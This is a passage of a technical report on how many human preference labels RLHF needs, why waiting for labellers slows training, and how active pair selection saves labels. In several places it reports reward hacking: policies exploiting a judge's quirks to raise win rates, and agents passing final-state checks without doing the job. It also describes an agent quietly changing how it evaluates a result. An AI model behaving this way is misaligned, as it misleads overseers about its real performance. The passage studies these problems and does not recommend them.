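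Scoring each step of a response separately can help. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) scored the steps of maths solutions automatically. A model finished the solution several times from each step, and the step's score was the share of those attempts that reached the correct final answer. Reward models trained on these scores were better at picking correct maths solutions than those trained only on final answers. Results were mixed on science questions and coding, for which the researchers had no step scores. A person would have to check every step, so each response would take longer to judge.

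### Thousands of kinds of request

An assistant also handles many kinds of request, so each kind gets few labels. If 200,000 labels cover 1,000 kinds equally, each kind gets 200 labels, which carry about 9 bytes in total. Two hundred labels are too few to detect a 55% preference within any one kind, so the reward model has to rely on patterns that hold across many kinds, such as a general preference for clear answers.

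Varied prompts are still worth collecting. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions with as many as 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, using more questions worked better than using more solutions per question. But *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that high-quality prompts are scarce, because models got worse when researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% and then 50%.

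### Better responses become harder to find

Even perfect labels would bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a search for the best of many responses whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of 10 random responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Each further step up takes many more responses, and every comparison covers only two. The researchers prove that the average gain in quality cannot exceed:

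σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the policy's KL divergence from its starting model.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Small reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. The gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, matching the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a second time would take a total of about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well and implies a total of 150 million. Both totals are far beyond the range of the experiment, but human labellers could not supply either. Bai and colleagues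 had already found a roughly logarithmic trend with real crowdworkers, where each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about the same amount.

The formula applies when someone chooses all the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Methods that choose pairs as they learn might do better. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

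The KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the initial model, sets a separate limit on improvement. With a divergence of 2, the average gain cannot exceed 2 standard deviations, and a gain of 4 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 8. Developers could let each label move the policy further, but the policy might then lose other skills. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at some standard language tests, so they mixed text from the initial training into the reinforcement learning. In one of Hou and colleagues' runs, a policy's score on a maths test rose from 48.2% to 53.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.4% to 69.4%.

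### What happened when researchers added more data

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues found that RLHF benefits little from extra data. They trained more than 20 models with between 9 billion and 200 billion parameters. When they trained policies on over 200,000 prompts, scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Larger policies also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

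The extra data in that experiment was prompts for training the policy, which require no human judgement. The reward model, by contrast, kept getting better at picking correct solutions as its training data grew from an eighth of the maths questions to all 11,000. The labels for those questions recorded whether an answer was correct, so the result provides little evidence about labels that depend on taste. The researchers suggested that inaccurate reward models might explain the policies' poor results, in which case better preference data could help.

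The study, from December 2024, used reward models that stayed fixed while the policy trained. The online method that Asghari and colleagues published in 2026 scaled better.

### Why a change of style needs few examples

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests why RLHF can work even though labels carry so little information. Initial training provides an enormous amount of information, but most of it concerns which word comes next, and only a little concerns how to do a particular task well. Reinforcement learning provides very few bits, all of them about the task. The essay reports that strong gains can appear after as few as ten training steps. At 512 attempts per step, the number that DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero model, ten steps supply at most 640 bytes of right-or-wrong verdicts.

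Reinforcement learning works only if the model can already do the task some of the time. It could not teach a model English from nothing, because that would take far too many bits of information, but it can make a model use its existing abilities more often.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* provides some experimental support. The company's researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits if each verdict carries one. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on with 3 million adjustable numbers. The model learned as well as when they adjusted all of its weights. The experiment shows how small a useful change can be, but not how many human labels it would take, because a program checked the answers.

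Changes of style or attitude seem to need few examples for the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Solaiman and Dennison trained language models on a small set of texts written to reflect particular values. The models then followed those values more closely when answering questions. Like InstructGPT, such models can already write in many styles and only have to learn which one people want.

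Even for style, current methods extract much less information from labels than they could. Choosing one of 1,000 styles that a model already knows takes 10 bits. At 0.36 bits per label, about 28 labels would be enough in principle, if every comparison were perfectly chosen and training lost no information. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels to teach a cheerful style, about 180 times as many.

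## How does waiting for people slow model improvement?

People need time to read responses and choose between them, and for some tasks nobody can tell for days or weeks whether the model did well. A simple formula adds these delays to the time that training and testing take:

total days = k × (n·t / (m·h) + d + c)

Here k is the number of rounds. In each round:

- m labellers, each working h hours a day, make n judgements that take t hours each;
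- d days pass before the outcome is visible;
- training and testing the new model take c days.

A team of 100 labellers working six hours a day supplies 600 hours of judging a day. The first term, n·t / (m·h), then comes to:

| Judgements in the round | Five minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3 days | 33 days |
| 200,000 | 28 days | 333 days |

Hiring more people shortens only the labelling time. Two hundred labellers would finish the 28-day job in 14 days, but training and testing would take as long as before. The number of people a developer can hire is also limited. To get 200,000 hour-long judgements in three days, a developer would need about 11,000 people, which is more than a third of the professionals who Mercor says work on its platform each week across all fields.

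Hiring more people doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome. If outcomes appear after a week and each round depends on the outcomes of the one before, ten rounds take at least ten weeks, even if judging and training take no time.

In the formula, the steps of a round follow one another, but developers can overlap some of them. Suppose judging takes three days, and training and testing together take four. If labellers keep judging the old model's responses while the new one trains, a new version can appear every four days instead of every seven, but the labels are always one version out of date.

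### Weekly and monthly rounds

Bai and colleagues needed few people for their weekly retraining at Anthropic. In that final phase of the project, they collected 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks, or about 4,400 per update. Even if each comparison took five minutes, about a dozen people could complete that many in a week.

Meta also collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches, but on a much larger scale. According to *Llama 2*, the first of the 14 batches had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Meta kept to a weekly schedule as the batches grew 45-fold because it added annotators and they became faster with practice. The work also became harder over time, as the average conversation nearly doubled in length and annotators rated more pairs as almost equal. Meta trained only five successive versions with RLHF on these 14 batches, so new models appeared less often than new labels.

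*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for Llama 3. In each round, Meta collected new judgements on the latest models' responses, and it made the prompts harder as the models improved, to target their remaining weaknesses. Developers can't plan this kind of labelling entirely in advance, because they have to see where one version fails before they can write prompts for the next.

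Developers still normally run RLHF in repeated rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers update the preference data, reward models, test prompts and safety policies. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel*, one of the most detailed recent accounts, shows a roughly monthly cycle. Meta built seven versions of its chat model between January and July 2024, then released eight more between August 2024 and April 2025. Four batches of preference labels from autumn 2024 are dated 25, 31 and 41 days apart.

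At that pace, a mistake can take months to undo. The share of chats in which the model broke its character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 17.9% in the fourth, then rose to 22.2% in the fifth. It didn't fall to 5.8% until the eighth.

Some products get updated models much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the coding company Cursor can release an updated model as often as every five hours, using feedback from people already using the product.

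### A few large rounds or many small ones

Splitting a fixed number of judgements into more rounds adds no judging time, but each extra round adds d + c, the wait for the outcome plus the time for training and testing. If that comes to three days, the same 100 labellers could make 21,600 five-minute judgements or 1,800 hour-long ones in that time. An extra round therefore saves time only if fresher data reduces the number of judgements needed by at least that many. The longer each judgement takes, the more sense it makes to use small rounds.

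Fresher data can improve a model substantially. In one *CharacterFlywheel* test, Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The model trained on newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much active users used the product) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly people used it at all). The test varied the prompts, so it did not measure how much newer labels alone would have helped.

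Smaller batches also help when a program chooses which pairs people compare, because each choice can draw on more of the earlier answers. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), such methods produced better reward models with small batches than with large ones, and the results were generally more stable. This held for all three language models in the experiment.

The disadvantage of small rounds is that models must be retrained more often. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic RLHF improves as the rounds get shorter, but that training new models each time takes a lot of computing. Since each round trains again on all the labels so far, eight equal rounds process 4.5 times as many labels as a single pass over the final dataset, and eighty rounds process about 40 times as many. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives the same reason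 for collecting labels in large batches and updating the policy only occasionally.

The online method that Asghari and colleagues tested avoids this retraining, but people would answer more slowly than their simulated judge. Collecting 20,000 judgements, 64 at a time, takes 313 batches. If 64 people were always ready and each judgement took five minutes, the judging alone would take 26 hours. If each judgement took an hour, it would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. Every batch would also have to wait for its slowest labeller. If the outcomes took a week to appear, 313 successive batches would take six years.

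### Asking people less often

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how rarely an algorithm can stop to ask people without learning much less. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The policy produces pairs of attempts, and a program tracks how much information labels on those pairs would add. Nobody judges anything yet.
2. Once the measure of information has grown by a set factor, the program picks the most informative pairs and sends them all to people at once. It stops adding pairs when the selection is as informative as one label on every pair would have been.
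3. The reward model trains on the new labels, and the process starts again.

People can judge all the pairs in a batch at the same time, so the number of waits depends on the number of batches. The researchers prove that this number is at most:

f / ln(1 + C) × ln(1 + s·T / f)

T is the number of pairs of attempts, f is the number of features that determine people's preferences, and s is a constant that depends on the size of the features and a few settings. C sets how long the program waits before asking people. If C is 1, it asks whenever the measure of information has doubled.

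With ten features and s equal to 1, the limit is about 110 batches for 20,000 pairs. It rises to only about 143 for 200,000 pairs, because the number of batches grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Waiting longer between batches reduces the number, but weakens the guarantee on how far the policy falls short of the best one during training. If the program waits until the measure has grown tenfold, the limit for 20,000 pairs drops to 33 batches, but the guaranteed maximum for the total shortfall is about three times as high as with constant updating.

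These numbers are far lower than 20,000 stops, but 110 weekly batches would still take more than two years. The limit also rises quickly with the number of features. With 1,000 features, it is about 4,400 batches for 20,000 pairs, and preferences about an assistant's answers may well depend on more features than that. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features and that a training routine can reliably find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

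The method reduces waiting, but it doesn't necessarily reduce labelling or computation. In the worst case, any algorithm with a comparable guarantee needs a number of labels proportional to T. The program also has to retrain the policy for each new pair of attempts, even while it is waiting to ask people. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with preferences computed from the task's true score. Choosing informative pairs gave the best performance and needed far fewer labels than asking about every pair. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a language model with real labellers.

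### When the outcome appears late

A labeller can judge an AI tutor's explanation immediately, but developers may have to wait a month for the student's exam to find out whether it helped. They can avoid the wait by training on the labeller's judgement, but an explanation that seems clear to a labeller may not help the student.

Before fully adopting each new version of its chat model, Meta gave it to a random group of users, usually 10% of traffic, and compared them for a week with a group of the same size using the old version. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, had looked especially good beforehand. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model rated its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions typically scored 50–65%. Engagement depth then fell by 2.9% with version 12.

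Another reward model, trained on labels from internal conversations, had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, so an earlier warning was available. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aims for about 60%. This makes each update safer but limits how much it can change the model, so a large improvement takes more rounds, each with its own week of testing.

Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The FIL Hypothesis* that slow feedback will become a fundamental limit on AI methods that learn purely from large amounts of data. A million checks done one after another take 12 days if each lasts a second and 114 years if each lasts an hour. By their count, the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games and the language model DeepSeek-R1 from about five million problems, and each check took less than a second.

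The figure of 114 years is too pessimistic for most training, because a model can make many attempts without waiting for each one to be checked. If a model made 512 attempts per step, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, a million attempts would take about 1,950 steps. At an hour per step, that would take 81 days. At a week per step, it would take 37 years, so very slow checks remain a serious obstacle even when many run in parallel.

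Rozanov and colleagues suggest dividing a task into stages that each have their own check. For code that runs on graphics chips, a program can test whether the code compiles, then whether its output is correct, then how fast it runs. A model can learn from a compilation error without waiting for the speed test. When feedback comes from people, developers can look for early signs of satisfaction. Meta, for example, trained a model to predict whether a user would continue a conversation within ten minutes. Such signs arrive quickly but may miss the problems that the later outcome would reveal.

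### Longer tasks make each judgement slower

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, now attempt much longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that the length of task agents complete in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes people, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If the time needed to judge a task grew at the same rate, a five-minute judgement would take an hour in about two years. The 100 labellers in the earlier example would then need 33 days instead of three to make 20,000 judgements.

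Judging time may grow more slowly than that, because much of a long task is routine. In one 22-minute run described in the same work, the agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside its own session. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A reviewer could judge the run in a minute, but only after someone had found those two actions.

*Transect* (2026) describes a "human attention bottleneck" in which scarce experts have to review hundreds or thousands of pages of an agent's activity and connect events that are far apart. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a small change to how it evaluates a result, which can alter the conclusion of a research project. A person who saw only the finished report might not notice the change.

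Long tasks also delay the start of judging. Cursor's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours in the background, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result. If each judgement becomes more informative, developers may need fewer of them, which would offset some of the delay.

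Testing gets slower too. Detecting a 55% preference for a new version takes about 780 comparisons, as calculated earlier. If each comparison requires two eight-hour runs, the agents run for about 12,500 hours in total. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the computing bill, and *Transect* notes that evaluators can often afford only a few repetitions.

Automatic checks don't easily take over this work. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), simple tests of the final state, such as whether an agent reached the right screen, become less informative as tasks get longer, because the agent has more ways to pass without doing the job. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), eleven AI judges also struggled to spot subtle failures in long computer tasks that appeared complete.

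### Where people are the slowest step

The formula also shows how much time a developer would save by replacing the labellers with an instant, equally good judge. Suppose training and testing take a week. With 20,000 five-minute judgements, a round takes about ten days, so the replacement would cut it to seven and make it 1.4 times as fast. With hour-long judgements, a round takes 40 days, so the replacement would make it nearly six times as fast.

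Human judging's share of the delay depends heavily on how quickly a developer can train and test, so faster computers can make that share larger. If training and testing took five hours, as long as Cursor's whole cycle, even three days of judging would make up more than 90% of the round.

Some testing also requires waiting for people. Meta released a new chat model only after it had passed automatic checks and a review by red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Using preference labels more efficiently would not shorten that review.

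Engineers also need time to find out why a model behaves badly. Meta's model often answered in English when people wrote to it in Hindi, partly because the reward model favoured English replies. The team gathered examples of the failure and collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model, and the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. Someone had to discover the problem and trace its cause before the team could collect those pairs.

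For many skills, no person has to judge the attempts. Programs can check answers to maths problems and run tests on code, so the speed of improvement depends on computing, engineering and the supply of good problems. In other fields, the slow step is a physical process or an experiment. Rozanov and colleagues estimate that checking a real chemical synthesis takes between an hour and several weeks, and that checking an idea in automated language-model research can take from less than a day to several months.

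The table shows which step is likely to be slowest for different kinds of improvement, assuming the team of 100 labellers and about a week for training and testing.

| What the developer wants to improve | Slowest step | Would more labellers help? |
|---|---|---|
| The tone or style of short replies | Training and testing, since 5,000 five-minute judgements take less than a day | Very little |
| Long work that only experts can assess, such as treatment plans | Judging | Yes, if enough experts are available |
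| Effects that appear later, such as whether students remember a lesson | Waiting for the outcome | No |
| Maths and code with reliable automatic tests | Computing and engineering | No |
| Chemical synthesis or machine-learning research | Running the experiments | No |

Coding agents belong in more than one row of the table. A test can show that a new feature works, but the person who asked for it may have wanted something simpler, or may object to changes elsewhere in the program. Jackson and colleagues say the computer in a coding task is much easier to simulate than the person using it. As automatic tests speed up the rest of the training, waiting for that person's judgement is likely to become the slowest part.

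## How far can better questions reduce the number of human judgements?

Google DeepMind's online method, published in March 2026, needed fewer than 20,000 judgements where offline training needed 200,000, but the judgements came from a Google model rather than people. Other studies have found smaller savings or none, and it is still unknown how much of the tenfold saving would remain with human labellers.

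### Asking where the reward model is unsure

Active exploration means choosing comparisons by how much people's judgements of them are likely to improve the reward model. The usual alternative is to pick two of the policy's responses at random. Active exploration requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, which a single score for each response can't provide. Two equal scores may mean that the responses are equally good, or that the model had no similar responses in its training data.

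Researchers usually get this measure from an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same labels but start with different random weights. The networks make similar predictions where the labels provide enough information, and their predictions differ elsewhere.

Suppose a labeller could compare either two birthday messages or two explanations of a tax rule. Every network gives each birthday message a 50% chance of winning. Half the networks give the shorter tax explanation a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, so the average prediction is 50% for both pairs. A label on the birthday messages can't show which networks are right, because they all made the same prediction. A label on the tax explanations provides 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

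The variance of the predicted probabilities captures this difference, as it is zero for the birthday messages and 0.16 for the tax explanations. It also stays low when the networks disagree about the size of the gap between two scores but agree on the winner. If their estimates of the gap range from 4 to 8, they all give the better response at least a 98% chance of being chosen. If the estimates range from −1 to 1, the range is half as wide, but the chances run from 27% to 73%. Selecting pairs by this variance therefore favours those whose winner is still in doubt, as Zhao and Jun recommend.

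The DeepMind group had already used an ensemble in *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They chose pairs of responses by double Thompson sampling, in which a program picks one network from the ensemble at random and takes the response it scores highest, then does the same with another random network. People then compared the two responses. The reward model needed far fewer comparisons to perform well, but the language model that wrote the responses never changed, whereas the 2026 work trains both together.

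### One batch of the DeepMind algorithm

Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, one of Google's smaller language models. They used 200,000 different prompts for training, covering subjects such as writing, coding, maths and science, and kept 2,000 more for tuning and testing. Each batch of 64 prompts goes through the same steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. It draws each token from the five it considers most likely, so the responses vary.
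2. The 16 responses form 120 possible pairs. For every pair, 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict the chance that one response wins.
3. The program finds the pair with the greatest variance across those predictions and sends it for judgement.
4. The reward model trains on the 64 new choices. The small networks then train on the same choices, one by one, while the large shared part of the model stays fixed.
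5. The policy trains on the judged pairs, and also on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt. It then writes responses to another 64 prompts and trains on the reward model's scores for those, with no new labels.

Each small network has a trainable part and a fixed random part. The fixed parts give different outputs for unfamiliar responses, and training brings the networks' predictions together only where there are labels. Because the networks share the main body of the reward model, they add less than 5% to its parameters.

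In the researchers' example, a prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", between which a labeller could only choose at random. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning.

Online training had a further problem. In earlier versions, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse model. The researchers solved it with a small positive constant, ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. The signal that strengthens or weakens a response becomes:

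p − ½ + ε

p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response beats its partner. Without the nudge, a response with a 60% chance gets +0.10 and its partner gets −0.10. If ε were 0.02, they would get +0.12 and −0.08. The researchers don't explain why this works. A plausible reason is that making a poor response less likely moves probability towards other text, some of which may be worse. The nudge may keep more of the probability on text the policy already writes.

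### What produced the tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues compared offline RLHF, periodic RLHF, online RLHF with random pairs, and online RLHF with the highest-variance pairs. They measured each policy by its win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The other three methods all did much better than offline RLHF, and online RLHF with the highest-variance pairs did best.

The researchers reported the tenfold saving only for the full method, so it can't be divided neatly between online updating and better pairs. The two online versions differ in little except how they choose pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice fairly well. The comparison between offline and online training isolates the effect of fresh labels less well. As the researchers describe it, the offline version had no affirmative nudge, and its policy trained on two ordered pairs of responses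 for each label, whereas the online policy trained on about eight. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh labels may therefore come from better use of each label.

They also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online method. A likely reason is that a reward model can apply what it learns from one label to many responses that nobody has judged.

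*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives separate figures for repeated rounds and for exploration. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels. Their method, DEPO, turns each pair of responses into a list of numbers and tracks which kinds of pair have already been labelled. During training, it adds a bonus that is larger for kinds with few labels.

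| | Narrow set of prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO after one round | 62.4% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary DPO after three rounds | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| DEPO after three rounds | 74.1% | 92.8% |

Two more rounds of DPO raised the win rate by 10 to 13 percentage points, while the bonus added 1.6. The extra rounds also added labels, so fresher data doesn't account for all of their benefit. In the last round, DPO gained 5.9 points on the narrow prompts and 4.1 on the general ones. If a fourth round gained as much, the bonus would provide about a third of a round's gain and save roughly a tenth of the labels.

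The bonus helped more on programming problems, where the response that passed more tests counted as the preferred one. The share of medium-difficulty problems solved rose from 14.5% with DPO to 18.8% with DEPO, but the share of hard problems solved rose only from 8.7% to 9.7%.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate, w, after n labels:

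w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The curve reaches 50% when n equals a. After that, the share of comparisons the policy loses keeps shrinking, and b sets how fast. If b were 0.1, ten times as many labels would cut that share by about a fifth.

To find the saving, let a₀ and b₀ describe offline training, and a₁ and b₁ the new method. Offline training needs N labels to match n labels of the new method when both lose the same share:

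(N/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n/a₁)^(−b₁)

Solving for N and dividing by n gives the gain:

N/n = C × n^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

C is a constant that depends on the fitted values. If the exponents b₀ and b₁ were equal, the gain would be the same at every n. If b₁ is larger, the gain under this formula grows without limit as n increases.

The projection goes from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million. The number of labels rises 50-fold and the gain 100-fold, so 50^(b₁/b₀ − 1) must equal 100. This gives:

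b₁/b₀ = 1 + ln 100 / ln 50 ≈ 2.2

The projection therefore depends on the new method's exponent being about 2.2 times the offline one. If ten times as many offline labels cut the share of losses by 10%, ten times as many labels with the new method would have to cut it by about 20%. Small changes in this ratio make a large difference:

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at a million labels, if it is 10 at 20,000 |
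|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.2 | about 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 2,400 |

Such a ratio is hard to measure when the win rate rises slowly with the number of labels. Suppose ten times as many offline labels raised the win rate from 60% to 65%. An error of one percentage point at 65% would then change the estimated number of offline labels needed to match that win rate by a factor of about 1.6.

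The projection also goes far beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so a million labels is at least five times the tested range, and a billion is 5,000 times. Nobody could check the offline half of the projection with human judgements, since even Meta collected only 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

The chosen curve cannot level off below 100%, although the real win rate almost certainly does. For some prompts, such as the one about water-rich foods, the starting model may already give the best possible answer, so no policy can beat it more than half the time. If this were true of 20% of prompts, the overall win rate could never exceed 90%.

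A plateau could raise or lower the gain. If offline training levelled off at 70% and the new method went on to 75%, no number of offline labels would match it and the gain would be infinite. Hou and colleagues saw policies level off when the reward model stayed fixed. If the new method levelled off first, offline training could catch up and the gain would shrink. The measured tenfold saving doesn't depend on whether either method plateaus, but the thousandfold figure does, because it comes from the fitted curves.

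### One simulator made the choices and scored the result

The Gemini-based reward model that stood in for people in the DeepMind experiment was trained on real human feedback. It chose between two responses at random, using the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gave for their scores, so its choices included some noise. But that noise exactly matched the formula assumed by the reward model that learned from those choices, and people's choices may not follow that formula.

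Asghari and colleagues argue that their results will probably carry over to people, because the simulator is much larger than the model they trained and so has more complex preferences. Its size makes the task harder than copying a small reward model, but the experiments don't test what happens when labellers tire, misread an answer or want different things.

The same simulator also calculated the final win rates. A method that learns the simulator's preferences faster would also learn its quirks faster, such as a bias toward a certain format. If the policy then exploited those quirks, its win rate would rise as if it had improved.

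*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading win rate. The study trained policies to avoid harmful answers, using several automatic judges. Policies trained with a small, weak judge often won more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 percentage points. A Gemini-based judge is much stronger, so a collapse on that scale is less likely. An independent judge or a set of ability tests would have shown whether it happened.

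Other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment. Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to provide enough detail to reproduce their results. They took the prompts from an internal collection and don't give the size of the nudge.

### Results from other groups

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) describes a more recent method that saves labels by deciding which prompts need a judgement. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and every network in an ensemble votes for the best. A pair of responses goes to the judge when the votes are split, but the ensemble supplies the label when they mostly agree. These automatic labels are used to train the policy but never the ensemble, which would otherwise learn from its own mistakes.

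The scores below compare AERO with online DPO on random pairs and with SEA, a 2024 method that also uses an ensemble. They are win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with its own AI judge.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 40.5% with 38,400 labels | 12.9% with 64,000 labels |
| SEA | 44.4% with 27,300 labels | 14.2% with 45,300 labels |
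| AERO, early in training | 40.6% with 6,600 labels | 13.6% with 6,800 labels |
| AERO, at the end | 44.4% with 18,300 labels | 15.3% with 31,500 labels |

AERO matched online DPO with about a sixth of the labels on Llama and about a ninth on Qwen. It needed about a third fewer labels than SEA. These comparisons are more demanding than one with offline training, because online DPO already uses fresh responses. But the early results and all the Llama results come from single runs. No method was clearly best on a third model, which has 1 billion parameters.

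Better selection seems to account for much of AERO's saving. When Singhal and colleagues picked the same share of prompts at random to send to the judge, the policy did worse in all three repetitions. Their judge was a reward model that always preferred the response it scored higher, so no label was wrong. They leave tests with noisy or real human feedback to future work.

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection. They tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Their method first picks the prompts where the policy's responses are most unpredictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the policy's own implied scores. With a strong reward model as judge, win rates were around 50–60% whether they chose the pairs this way or at random. With GPT-5 mini as judge, training on random pairs gave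 higher win rates.

Selection also made each cycle about 20 times slower. This slowdown matters a lot when an automatic judge answers immediately, but much less when the developer has to wait days for people to answer.

Active selection did prevent some failures. When the small model Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, training on randomly chosen pairs lowered its accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 points on average, though results varied very widely between runs. Active selection left its accuracy almost unchanged. This effect was much smaller in the stronger models.

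This result doesn't directly contradict the DeepMind one. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which doesn't use an ensemble. A large difference in implied scores often means that the winner is already predictable, whereas the DeepMind algorithm selects pairs on which its networks' predictions differ.

### The best pair depends on what the label trains

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough comparison of selection methods, found that choosing the most uncertain pairs can be worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models of very different abilities. Each method chose one pair of responses per prompt, and a large language model judged the pair. The researchers then used each method's dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

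| Rule for choosing pairs | Policy's average gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on its benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| A large Qwen model against a tiny one, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

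Scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. Policies learned most from pairs with a large gap in quality, and did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less from selection and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset.

Reward models and DPO use labels differently, which is why these results seem to conflict with the earlier calculation that pairs with an obvious winner carry little information. A reward model is trained to predict which response people prefer, so it learns most from pairs where the preference is uncertain. DPO uses the pair itself as an example of what to write and what to avoid. Two strong responses that differ slightly make a poor example, especially if the judge picks the wrong one.

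The DeepMind algorithm sends the judge the pair with the greatest variance, but also trains the policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. AERO similarly sends uncertain pairs to the judge and automatically labels the pairs its ensemble is most confident about. Using different pairs for judging and training may help explain why both methods benefit from uncertainty, even though simply training DPO on the most uncertain pairs doesn't help.

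The method that Oh and colleagues tested also favours large differences, so large gaps in quality don't explain everything. But that method takes all its responses from one policy, and these probably differ much less in quality than responses from 30 models.

The last row of the table also limits what we can conclude from *ActiveUltraFeedback* about human labour. With DPO, pairing a large model's responses with a tiny model's gave the best policy and needed no judgements. That dataset did much worse with two other training algorithms, while random pairs did well if there were enough of them. Still, for common tasks with DPO, much of the saving in judgements comes from using pairs that need little or no judging.

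### Exploration bonuses that waste labels

Several methods let the policy choose the pair of responses to compare and add a bonus for responses that might be better than they seem. Li and Yan prove that this approach can fail badly. One of their examples is VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation), whose bonus depends on how much better a response might be than those of a fixed reference policy.

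Suppose there are three possible responses. One scores 1, the other two score 0, and the reference policy always writes the good one. Until someone compares a bad response with the good one, the labels can't rule out that the bad one is much better, so the bonus pushes the policy to write the two bad responses. VPO takes both responses in each comparison from the policy, so people keep comparing the bad responses with each other, and their labels provide no information about the good one.

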